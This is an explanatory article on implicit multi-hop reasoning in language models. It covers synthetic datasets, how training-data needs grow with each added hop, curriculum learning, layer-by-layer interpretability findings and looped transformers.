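# Implicit multi-hop reasoning in language models and its growing need for training data

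## The question and the synthetic task built to test it

Implicit multi-hop reasoning is a language model's ability to answer a question that depends on several facts in sequence without writing down any intermediate step. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", for example, one must first find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher. A language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, can write out those steps or give the answer at once. Safety researchers are interested in the difference because people can read and check written steps, while steps inside the network are much harder to follow. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to answer such questions at once, with chains of two, three and four facts. The models learned to do this, but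 the number of training questions they needed rose steeply with every added fact.

### Facts, hops and forward passes

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Suppose that Jennifer's instructor is Frank and that Frank's teacher is Helen. The two triples are (Jennifer, instructor, Frank) and (Frank, teacher, Helen), and the three people in them are entities. If every entity has exactly one object for each relation, a relation behaves like a mathematical function: instructor(Jennifer) = Frank. The whole question is then one function applied to the result of another, teacher(instructor(Jennifer)) = Helen. Each application of a relation is a hop. A k-hop question starts from an entity e and applies k relations in a row:

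answer = rₖ(… r₂(r₁(e)) …)

Frank is the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that is needed to answer the question but isn't named in it. In English, the question lists the relations in the reverse of the order in which they are applied, so "teacher" comes first even though it is applied last.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small network then updates the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and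 it produces one token.

With a chain of thought, a model first writes "Jennifer's instructor is Frank". It makes a new forward pass for every token, and each pass reads the text so far, so Frank's name re-enters at the bottom of the stack and the second hop becomes an ordinary lookup. In implicit reasoning, both lookups have to fit into a single pass. (Much of the literature says "latent reasoning", a wider term for any reasoning in a model's hidden states rather than in text.) Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that information moves only upward, so the layers holding the first fact must come before the layers holding the second. If a model stores Jennifer's instructor in layer 20 and Frank's teacher in layer 10, the pass is already beyond layer 10 when Frank's name becomes available. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers,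 they would be in the right order about half the time.

### What earlier work had found

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. The models often failed even when they could answer each hop separately. This shortfall is called the compositionality gap, and it is measured as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose single hops it gets right. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) still found a gap of 72 percent in the smallest model of Meta's Llama 3 family and 39 percent in the largest.

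Despite these failures, there is some evidence of multi-hop reasoning inside language models. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked for traces of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, in the hidden vectors. When they changed a prompt so that it pointed to the bridge entity, the trace grew stronger in about 70 percent of cases. In about 60 percent of cases, strengthening the trace directly moved the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the bridge entity. Both effects occurred together in about 40 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but hardly better at the second.

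Correct answers were hard to interpret too, because a model can reach them without reasoning. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to identify the year, 1984, and then the host. But Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in many documents, so a model that has only learned this association will also give the right answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models still reached 80 percent on the paper's measure of silent composition when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year.

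Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a different filter. They cut parts out of each question and checked whether the model still produced the answer. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it has skipped the step from the song to John Lennon, so its answer to the full question isn't evidence that it reasoned in two hops. The filter removed roughly 10 to 14 percent of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. Both kinds of filter help, but neither can prove that a model reasoned in two hops, because nobody can search a training corpus of that size for every passage that might reveal an answer.

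Invented facts avoid this difficulty. If the experimenter makes up the link between Jennifer and Frank and the link between Frank and Helen, no outside document connects Jennifer with Helen. If the experimenter also trains the model from scratch, they know every sentence it has seen. A model that then answers withheld questions much more accurately than it could by guessing must have combined the facts in some way.

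Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used this approach for two hops in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an 8-layer transformer on all the single facts and a portion of the two-hop combinations. After about 14,000 steps, the model fit its training data almost perfectly but had never scored above 9.2 percent on unseen combinations. They continued training, and after roughly fifty times as many steps as the fitting had taken, accuracy on unseen combinations was close to perfect. Generalization that comes long after a model has memorized its training data is called grokking.

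The delay before the model generalized depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts in the training data. In that run the ratio was 7.2. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed had no such effect.

The late success was on unseen combinations, questions that join facts in a new way although each fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test on another 5 percent of the facts, which the model learned individually but never saw in a two-hop question. On these uncomposed facts, the model still scored zero after two million steps because of where the network stores its facts. Balesni and colleagues found the same failure in large pretrained models. They trained the models on invented marriages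 and birthplaces, and included two-hop questions about some of the couples. When asked for the birthplace of a spouse in one of the other couples, the models did no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps.

By the end of 2024, there was good evidence that a transformer can learn two hops implicitly, given enough composed examples or long enough training. It was still an open question how these requirements change for three or four hops, and Yao and colleagues designed their dataset to answer it.

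### The dataset

The dataset describes an invented society. The small version has 250 people and 10 relations, and the large version has 500 people and 20 relations. Every person has a distinct first name, and every relation is a word such as "instructor", "advisor" or "employer". All of these names are single tokens, so the model gives its whole answer in one prediction.

The people are divided into five tiers of equal size, with 50 people per tier in the small version and 100 in the large one. Each person has one link for every relation, and each link leads to someone in the tier directly above. The small version has ten relations, so each person has ten links to the next tier. There are five tiers so that a four-hop chain starting at the bottom ends at the top.

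The training data contains a profile for every person, a text that lists all of that person's facts. People in the top tier have nobody above them, so their profiles point to an extra set of 100 names that no question uses. For consistency, these filler profiles ensure that the answers to four-hop questions, like the answers to two-hop and three-hop questions, are people with profiles of their own.

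The questions follow one template, "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with more relations for longer chains, and each starts from someone in the bottom tier. The small version has 50 possible starting people and a choice of 10 relations at each hop, so there are 50 × 10ᵏ questions with k hops. The large version has 100 × 20ᵏ. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the large design to test transformers that run the same layers several times in one pass. It gives the general formula as a fifth of the number of entities, times the number of relations to the power k.

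The two-hop training sets contain 4,000 questions in the small version and 20,000 in the large. The sizes of the other training sets are multiples of these base budgets (×2, ×5 and so on, up to ×100).

| Hops | Possible questions, small | Share in a base budget of 4,000 | Possible questions, large | Share in a base budget of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 80% | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 8% | 800,000 | 2.5% |
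| 4 | 500,000 | 0.8% | 16,000,000 | 0.125% |

A four-hop question uses one fact from each of the lower four tiers, which together hold 4 × 100 × 20 = 8,000 facts in the large version. These facts determine the answers to all 16 million questions. A network that has learned to follow links can answer the questions from these facts, but one that stores each answer separately has no way to work out the answers it hasn't stored.

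Each tier of the small version holds 50 × 10 = 500 facts. Every question uses exactly one fact from each tier it passes through, so 4,000 questions use each of those facts eight times on average, whether they have two, three or four hops. In the large version, the average is ten. So if a base budget is enough for two hops but too small for four, the reason cannot be that individual facts appear less often in the longer questions; only the share of possible fact combinations that the training questions cover falls.

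The task is probably easier than its counterpart in ordinary text because every question starts at the bottom tier. A fact about a second-tier person is only ever the second hop, and a fact about a third-tier person only the third, so the model can store each fact once, at the depth where that hop occurs. In the random network that Wang and colleagues built, the same fact could be the first hop of one question and the second hop of another. Facts about real people can also serve as different hops in different questions.

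### The model, the training and the test

The model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel, and its vectors are 768 numbers long. Yao and colleagues made one change, replacing GPT-2's way of marking word order with rotary position embeddings, a newer method that encodes a token's position by rotating parts of its vector. They started from random weights, so the model had learned nothing about language or people beforehand. The network is tiny by 2026 standards, and one training run of 20,000 steps took about eight hours on a single graphics processor.

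Each model trained on the profiles and on questions of one chain length. Training lasted 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four-hop questions in the large version. Within a given task, the number of steps was the same for every training set size, so a larger set had more distinct questions, each repeated less often, with no extra training time. Each main experiment used three random seeds.

The model had to answer questions withheld from training, 3,000 of them for the longer chains, by producing the name immediately after reading each question. All possible answers to questions of a given length are in one tier, so a model that had learned only which tier to guess from would score 2 percent in the small version and 1 percent in the large.

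The training data contained every profile, including those of everyone in the test questions. Nearly every fact needed for the test questions had also been used in training questions, eight or ten times on average even at the base budget. Only particular sequences of links were left out of training. A high score therefore shows that the model can answer questions that combine facts in unseen ways, as Wang and colleagues' transformer eventually did, but not that it could reason with a new fact stated once in a profile and never used in a training question.

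## How much data each extra hop costs, and how a curriculum lowers the bill

With the base number of training questions, Yao and colleagues' models answered two-hop questions almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on three- and four-hop questions. The researchers then enlarged the training sets step by step. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. A dash means there were too few distinct questions for a training set of that size.

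| Dataset | Hops | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 99.8 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Small | 3 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Small | 4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Large | 2 | 99.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Large | 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 100 | – | – |
| Large | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |

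(For the small four-hop task at ×50, the paper's main table has 100 instead of 96.4.)

Yao and colleagues count a task as learned when accuracy passes 80 percent. By that standard, three hops took 20,000 questions (×5) on the small dataset and 200,000 (×10) on the large one. Four hops took 80,000 (×20) on the small dataset and 2 million (×100) on the large one.

Accuracy rises abruptly with more training data. After training on one million four-hop questions from the large dataset, the model scored 6.3 percent, and after two million it scored 100 percent. Low accuracy at one budget is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at twice that budget. More data also made learning faster. In one pair of three-hop runs, the model with the ×20 budget reached 100 percent by step 5,000, when the ×10 model was still at about 10 percent.

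Pretraining did not remove the need for extra data. OpenAI's released GPT-2, already trained on ordinary text, needed the same ×10 and ×100 increases on the large dataset as the network without pretraining. On the small dataset it needed more data than that network, ×10 for three hops and ×50 for four. Yao and colleagues suspect that untuned training settings and GPT-2's older position encoding caused the difference.

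Larger networks did not help either. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, trained from scratch on the small dataset, needed the same amounts of training data as GPT-2 small to pass 80 percent. GPT-2 Large has about 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), roughly six times as many as GPT-2 small. Each of these checks was a single run, and the researchers did not try the bigger networks on the large dataset, where extra hops require the most additional data.

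### Why longer chains need more questions

A longer chain has more facts to join and far more ways to join them. To find out which difference matters, Yao and colleagues used the large dataset's four-hop questions but limited how many relations could appear in the first two hops, while allowing all 20 in the third and fourth.

When each of the first two hops used only one relation, the model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions, the base budget, instead of 2 million. The number of questions it needed rose quickly as the researchers allowed more relations. They concluded that the amount of training data needed depends on the number of relation combinations rather than the number of facts in each question.

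The arithmetic fits this conclusion. Fixing the first two relations leaves 100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task, and 20,000 training questions are enough for both. But fixing the relations may also shorten the reasoning. Each starting person then always leads to the same person two tiers up, so the model can learn that connection as one link and needs fewer than four lookups. The experiment therefore doesn't completely separate the effect of the number of combinations from that of the number of steps.

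Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer an explanation of why a model needs so many combinations in its training data. Their data consists of randomly generated two-hop examples and never states the single facts, so a model can learn the intermediate step only from evidence that two beginnings are interchangeable. Suppose "the instructor of Jennifer" and "the advisor of Adam" both lead to Frank. Adding the same relation to either phrase then gives the same answer. A model trained on several examples of this agreement can use an answer it learned for one phrase to answer a new question about the other.

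Chang and colleagues proved how much data a learner needs if it relies only on such substitutions. Let n be the number of distinct tokens, and let m be the number of shared continuations that the learner must see before it treats two beginnings as equivalent. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the training set must grow as

nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/m

The exponent is thus at least 2 and below 2.5. In experiments with GPT-2-style models, the measured exponent was 2.26 for two hops and 2.58 for three, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 for two hops and 6 for three. The exponents were stable across models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which agrees with the results for GPT-2 Medium and Large. Here too, success came abruptly, with the two-hop model going from failure to full accuracy at around 20,000 examples when there were 50 tokens. When Chang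 and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate results, the three-hop exponent fell to 1.76, close to the exponents for two and five hops.

They suggest that their law helps explain the growth that Yao and colleagues found. It can explain only part of that growth, because it describes the effect of adding tokens while the number of hops stays fixed. Yao and colleagues' models also had the profiles, which state every fact directly.

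### Is the growth exponential?

On the large dataset, data budgets of ×1, ×10 and ×100 were enough for two, three and four hops. These results fit exponential growth, as Yao and colleagues describe it, but they cover only three chain lengths and the budgets are far apart. The true threshold lies between ×5 and ×10 for three hops and between ×50 and ×100 for four, so adding the fourth hop could have multiplied the data needed by anything from 5 to 20. On the small dataset, the range is 2 to 10. The researchers tested two hops only at ×1, which was enough, so the true requirement for two hops could be well below that.

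A steep power law would also fit some of these results. If the data requirement on the small dataset were proportional to k³·⁵, the thresholds would be about ×4 for three hops and ×11 for four, and both fall between the tested budgets.

The limit on training steps may also explain some of the failures here, because the model in the earlier two-hop experiment on grokking generalized long after it had fit its training data. The architecture matters too. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that transformers learned the large three-hop task faster when they repeated their layers more times, with training sets of 100,000 or 140,000 questions.

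*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured the computation used to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A power law fit the results better than an exponential. Computation grew as the reasoning depth raised to a power between 1.05 and 2.60, depending on the kinds of logic in the problems. This doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues, who counted distinct questions, but it shows that the resources needed for deeper reasoning need not grow exponentially.

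The number of training questions needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible questions. On the large dataset, the smallest successful training sets contained 50 percent of all two-hop questions, 25 percent of three-hop questions and 12.5 percent of four-hop questions. On the small dataset, the shares were 80, 40 and 16 percent. Each extra hop in the large dataset multiplied the number of possible questions by 20, but the size of the smallest successful training set by only 10. The models therefore generalized more widely on longer chains, though they needed more examples to do so.

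### Why easier examples should help

There is a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth, and the same theory offers a way around it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a related task. An element x from a set of N elements passes through 2k permutations, each of which reshuffles the set:

answer = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

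The prompt lists the σ permutations. The π permutations are hidden and stay the same in every example, so the learner must work them out from the data.

Their lower bound applies to learners limited to statistical queries. These learners can obtain only averages over the data, such as how often a certain input goes with a certain output, and not individual examples. Each average contains a small error. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, also relies on averages over examples, so the bound is a useful guide to what it can learn.

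If every training example has the full length k, the learner must either make exponentially many queries in k or get replies whose error is exponentially small. An average over s samples typically has an error of about 1/√s, so replies that precise would take exponentially many samples. Roughly kN log N examples would contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations, but finding them is hard because, roughly speaking, a partial solution is uncorrelated with the correct answers. A learner that has worked out some of the permutations therefore gets no sign that it is making progress.

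Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can learn k-step composition if it also trains on chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps. The number of examples it needs is then polynomial, on the order of k⁴N⁶ up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds whether the shorter chains come first or all lengths are mixed. With mixed data, the layers still learn in order, because each layer receives almost no useful signal until the one before it has learned its part. In a small experiment, a more ordinary transformer learned four-step composition from 100,000 examples of mixed lengths but failed when every example had four steps.

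The proofs use a simplified network with only attention layers and some weights fixed in advance. The data also differ, because Yao and colleagues' models always saw the single facts in the profiles and so never trained on full-length chains alone. The lower bound makes it less surprising how steeply their data requirements grew, but it doesn't predict the amounts they measured.

### Mixed and curriculum learning

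Yao and colleagues tested two ways of adding easier questions. In mixed learning, a model learning to answer four-hop questions trained on two-, three- and four-hop questions together. In curriculum learning, it began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. Both methods used the same easier questions and the same total number of training steps. The researchers also removed test questions that contained a shorter training question, so that a model couldn't reuse a memorized answer as part of a longer chain.

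The table shows the smallest amounts of training data with which accuracy passed 80 percent. The multiples count only questions of the target length, while the last two columns count all training questions.

| Dataset | Hops | Target length only | Mixed | Curriculum | All questions, target length only | All questions, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | ×5 | ×2 | ×2 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
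| Small | 4 | ×20 | ×10 | ×5 | 80,000 | 44,000 |
| Large | 3 | ×10 | ×10 | ×2 | 200,000 | 72,000 |
| Large | 4 | ×100 | ×100 | ×5 | 2,000,000 | 232,000 |

The curriculum made the largest difference on the large four-hop task, where it cut the four-hop data budget from ×100 to ×5. At ×5, the model reached 100 percent accuracy after training on only 0.6 percent of the 16 million possible four-hop questions. It also trained on 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, compared with 2 million without a curriculum. Counting the easier questions, the curriculum therefore reduced the training data by a factor of between eight and nine, rather than twenty. Yao and colleagues didn't tune the number of easier questions, so a smaller total might also work.

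Even with a curriculum, longer chains needed more training data. On the large dataset, training succeeded with a total of 20,000 questions for two hops, 72,000 for three and 232,000 for four, so each extra hop more than tripled the total.

Mixing worked well on the small dataset. At ×10, it raised four-hop accuracy from 9.2 to 99.8 percent. At ×5, accuracy averaged 71.3 percent but varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Mixing barely helped on the large dataset, where four-hop accuracy at ×50 was 7.2 percent with mixing and 6.3 percent without.

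This failure is consistent with the theorem, which shows that mixed data is enough under idealized training but doesn't guarantee success at any particular budget. A shortage of easy questions can't explain the failure either, at least at ×5, where easier questions made up more than half of the mixed training set and accuracy was still only 3.7 percent. Yao and colleagues think the curriculum does better because each stage builds on lookups that the network has already learned. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used the same easy-to-hard order for looped transformers in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*.

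### Curricula in pretrained language models

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, tried a curriculum on pretrained models with much longer chains. Each prompt supplies the facts as rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", with invented words in place of real categories. The model must give the next step of a proof from a starting fact to a goal. Several rules may apply at the start, and the model must pick, without writing out a search, the one that leads to the goal.

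Difficulty here means lookahead, the number of steps a search from the starting fact must take before it can tell which next step is correct. Each stage of the curriculum contains problems with every lookahead from 1 to a maximum, which rises once the model gets 98 percent of its 800 most recent training problems right. The pool of invented words grows with the maximum, which made training faster than starting with the full pool. A program generates as many problems as needed, so Huang and colleagues compared methods by computation instead of by the number of distinct questions.

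They tested Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters. For maximum lookaheads of 96 to 128, it eventually learned the task without a curriculum, but needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as with one. With a maximum of 256, it reached 98 percent accuracy with the curriculum and leveled off at about 45 percent without it. The deepest problems have two branches, so guessing would be right about half the time. When the curriculum raised the maximum by 64 at a time, training stalled at 128, while steps of 8 or 16 reached 256. Steps of 1 kept working but were slow.

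A lookahead of 256 is not equivalent to 256 hops in Yao and colleagues' task, because when the facts are in the prompt, a transformer can work on different parts of a chain at the same time and then join them. Wang, Nichani and colleagues' construction does this, doubling the length of the joined chain at each layer, so it needs far fewer layers than steps. Huang and colleagues' result shows that a curriculum can greatly extend implicit search through facts in the prompt, but not how far one could extend recall of facts stored in a model's weights.

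The training carried over to some other reasoning tests. With the same amount of computation, Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model, did better with a curriculum than without one on 11 of 14 benchmarks. The gain was statistically significant on eight of them. It was largest, at 14.3 points, on a version of ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction.

Progress slowed as the problems became deeper. Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open models that differ mainly in size, spent 42 percent of its computation on raising its lookahead from 70 to 75. Huang and colleagues described the slowdown with the curve

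L = Lₘₐₓ(1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵖ))

where L is the lookahead reached, C is the computation used, C₀ and p set the shape of the curve, and Lₘₐₓ is a ceiling. The estimated ceilings were 51 for Pythia-410M, 82 for Pythia-1.4B, 235 for Pythia-2.8B and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B. Size clearly helped within the Pythia family, but the much smaller Qwen model had the highest ceiling of all. Pretraining seems to be part of the reason: when Qwen3-0.6B started from random weights, its estimated ceiling fell to about 120. Pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, had shown no advantage in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

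The evidence for a ceiling is strongest for Pythia-1.4B, which reached 91 percent of its estimated limit. A curve with a ceiling, fitted to the first 70 percent of the model's completed stages, predicted the rest much more accurately than a power law without one. Pythia-2.8B stopped at a lookahead of 133, little more than half its estimated limit, and a test based on the training time for each stage could not distinguish the two curves. Every run used the same random seed, and a different curriculum might move the ceilings.

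## How the network chains facts layer by layer

Yao and colleagues examined how the model trained on two million questions from the large dataset successfully answers four-hop questions. The evidence suggests that it finds the people in the chain one after another, each in a later layer than the last. This order helps explain why longer chains need more layers, and why a transformer can learn a fact and still be unable to use it late in a chain.

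### Reading hidden vectors and replacing them

The researchers first froze the model and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to name one person in the chain from the vector at a single layer and position. If a probe works on new questions, the vector contains that person's identity in an easily readable form. They trained separate probes for the people reached at each of the four hops. Random guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

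In the question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name. Attention only carries information forward through the text, so no vector before "Jennifer" can contain anything about the people in her chain. The probes could read all the bridge entities and the answer only at the last position, a space after "Answer:". The model therefore seems to follow the whole chain at the position where it produces the answer.

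A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers turned to activation patching. They ran the model on one question, replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from another question, and let the remaining layers finish. They measured

effect = P(clean) − P(patched)

where the two terms are the probabilities of the correct answer without and with the replacement. For each hop, they chose a second question whose chain differed only in the person reached at that hop. For example, if the original chain reached Helen through Frank, the other might reach Helen through Adam.

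Changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in later layers. The second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth people mattered in even later layers. Each person seems to matter only until the network has found the next one.

Patching the vector at the fourth relation word still changed the answer as late as layer 4. But patching just the output of the small network inside each layer had an effect at the relation words only in layer 1. Yao and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers don't process the relation words any further, and that the last position reads each relation at the layer where it is used.

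### How the chain forms during training

The researchers repeated the patching on copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps. In the model trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three hops appeared together, around step 17,000 of 40,000. This fits the sudden jumps in accuracy, since a lookup for one hop barely helps the model answer until the others work too.

The curriculum model learned its first lookup while training on two-hop questions, its second after three-hop questions were added, and its third in the final stage. Each later lookup took its input from the earlier ones, which supports Yao and colleagues' explanation of why a curriculum reduces the data needed. But the comparison covers one model of each kind, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by disrupting the early lookups.

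### How many layers a chain needs

If each hop needs its own layers, a shallow network should fail on long chains. Yao and colleagues tested this on the small dataset by training networks of two to five layers on amounts of data that were enough for the 12-layer model. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
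| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The models needed three layers to exceed 90 percent accuracy on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four hops. By the 80 percent standard that the researchers used elsewhere, four layers were enough for both three and four hops. They call the experiment preliminary, and a shallow network might do better with more data or longer training. The results show that depth helps, but three chain lengths are too few to establish that the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops.

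The paper also offers a theorem. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers, p bits per number and H attention heads per layer, it states that answering k-hop questions requires

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

In the proof, Alice and Bob must answer a question together. Alice has the relations, and Bob has the name of the starting person. Because the relations come first in the text, Alice can run the network on them without Bob's help. Bob then has to process the last four tokens, and to do this he needs the results that the attention heads collect from Alice's part of the text. The theorem assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the starting person, so Alice can compute these results in advance and send them to Bob in 4LpdH bits.

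Bob can use this one message to find the answer for any starting person, so the message must identify the whole function formed by composing the relations. Its length in bits must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions. Yao and colleagues construct two relations over a set of entities whose sequences of length k produce at least 1.5ᵏ different functions. Telling these functions apart takes more than k/2 bits, which proves the bound.

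The bound is far too weak to explain the depth seen in the experiments. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it becomes L ≥ k/1,179,648, so a single layer satisfies it for any chain of up to about 1.18 million hops. Alice's message could hold 589,824 bits per layer, while 17.3 bits are enough to specify any sequence of four relations in the large dataset. The theorem also concerns a worst-case set of relations, and other sets may allow shortcuts. It assumes that attention does not depend on the starting person. Yao and colleagues saw no obvious way for such dependence to make the task easier, but they leave open whether the theorem holds without the assumption.

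Some networks need far fewer layers than hops. The transformer in Wang, Nichani and colleagues' theory of easy-to-hard training composes k hops in log₂k + 1 layers. Its prompt has a separate position for every element at every hop. The first layer computes where one hop leads from each position. In the next layer, each position attends to the position where its hop ended and copies the result from there, so it now holds the outcome of two hops. Each further layer doubles the number of hops.

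This doesn't contradict the theorem. Attention in the construction depends on where each partial chain has led, whereas the theorem assumes it doesn't. The construction also uses very wide vectors, with kN(3 + log₂k) numbers for k steps over N elements. Four steps over 100 elements take 2,000 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small, and the width grows faster than k. The construction also relies on a prompt that spells out half of the permutations. Yao and colleagues' questions give each relation as a single word, so they don't have a position for every possible person where the network could store partial chains before joining them.

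Complexity theory gives a separate reason to expect depth to grow, because if the standard conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length for every set of relations. But this argument doesn't establish how fast the number must rise. Linear growth is therefore a property of the method these models learned, and nobody has proved that every transformer needs it.

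### Facts that the later layers cannot use

Layer-by-layer lookup helps explain why models fail on multi-hop questions about uncomposed facts, which are stated in the training data but never used there in a multi-hop question. A model can answer a direct question about such a fact using its early layers. But the second hop happens in later layers, and nothing in training required those layers to store the fact too.

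Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the second hop in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts and on two-hop questions that used 95 percent of them. Accuracy rose late in training on test questions where only the first fact came from the other 5 percent, but it stayed near chance when the second fact did. Jiaran Ye and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2025. In their experiments, a fact worked as the second hop only if training had used it in that role.

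This happens because the model has already found the answer to a direct question by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear function reproduced this conversion almost perfectly but fit much less well for two-hop questions, in which the upper layers must combine the bridge entity with the second relation. They then trained only the upper layers on the uncomposed facts, supplying each fact's entity and relation as hidden vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop questions.

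Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a similar result by changing only the training text. They kept an ordinary 8-layer network and showed it each individual fact a second time with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model's accuracy on questions about uncomposed facts eventually rose from close to zero to 100%.

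The change worked only when the composed facts appeared in the new format along with the uncomposed ones. When the researchers removed all two-hop questions from training, the model couldn't answer any. They suggest that the composed facts link the new format to the method the model has learned for two hops. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on uncomposed facts also rose, but it didn't reach 100 percent before training ended. So an ordinary transformer can overcome the problem, at least for two hops in artificial data, if each fact appears in a suitable form in its training data.

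### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers address the storage problem by running the same layers several times, so a fact available in the first pass is also available in the second. Kohli, Yuekun Yao and colleagues first compared looped and ordinary models on two-hop questions, with 5 percent of the facts never appearing in such questions during training. A four-layer model that ran its layers once never learned to answer two-hop questions about these facts. With two passes it had some success, and with four it learned much faster. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through the four-layer model, failed however long it trained.

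In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a looped GPT-style model scored 97 percent when only the second fact was uncomposed and 84 percent when both facts were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the corresponding scores were 79 and 66 percent.

Kohli and colleagues then studied much longer chains, in a world of 200 entities and 10 relations. Their curriculum added the next chain length once the model reached 95 percent on the current one. Each length had 15,000 training questions. These cover three quarters of the 20,000 possible two-hop questions, but almost none of the 2 × 10²² possible 20-hop questions.

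The best model ran its four layers between two and eight times, with the number chosen at random for each batch. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to reach four hops, but then learned chains of up to 19 hops with very few additional steps. It passed 90 percent on 20, 21 and 22 hops after fewer than 8,000 more steps each. Most of the training apparently went into finding a rule that the model could then apply repeatedly.

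This is the clearest evidence that the number of questions needn't grow exponentially with every added hop. Looping may not be the only reason for the result, though. The model trained for more than thirty times as many steps as Yao and colleagues' longest runs, though with smaller batches, and its facts could occur at any hop instead of belonging to a fixed tier. Ordinary networks of 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned to handle more than two or three hops under this curriculum, but not as many as looped models with the same total depth.

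Longer chains still required more computation in each pass through the network. A looped model learned up to 13 hops with six repetitions (24 layers) and up to 16 hops with eight repetitions (32 layers), or about two layers per hop.

A looped model can also run more repetitions in use than in training. With extra repetitions, the model trained with eight repetitions on chains of up to 16 hops could answer 24-hop questions. When Kohli and colleagues trained several models on the same chains of up to 12 hops, extra repetitions let the model trained with six repetitions answer questions of up to 14 hops, and the model trained with eight answer questions of up to 19. Models trained with four or fewer repetitions did not improve.

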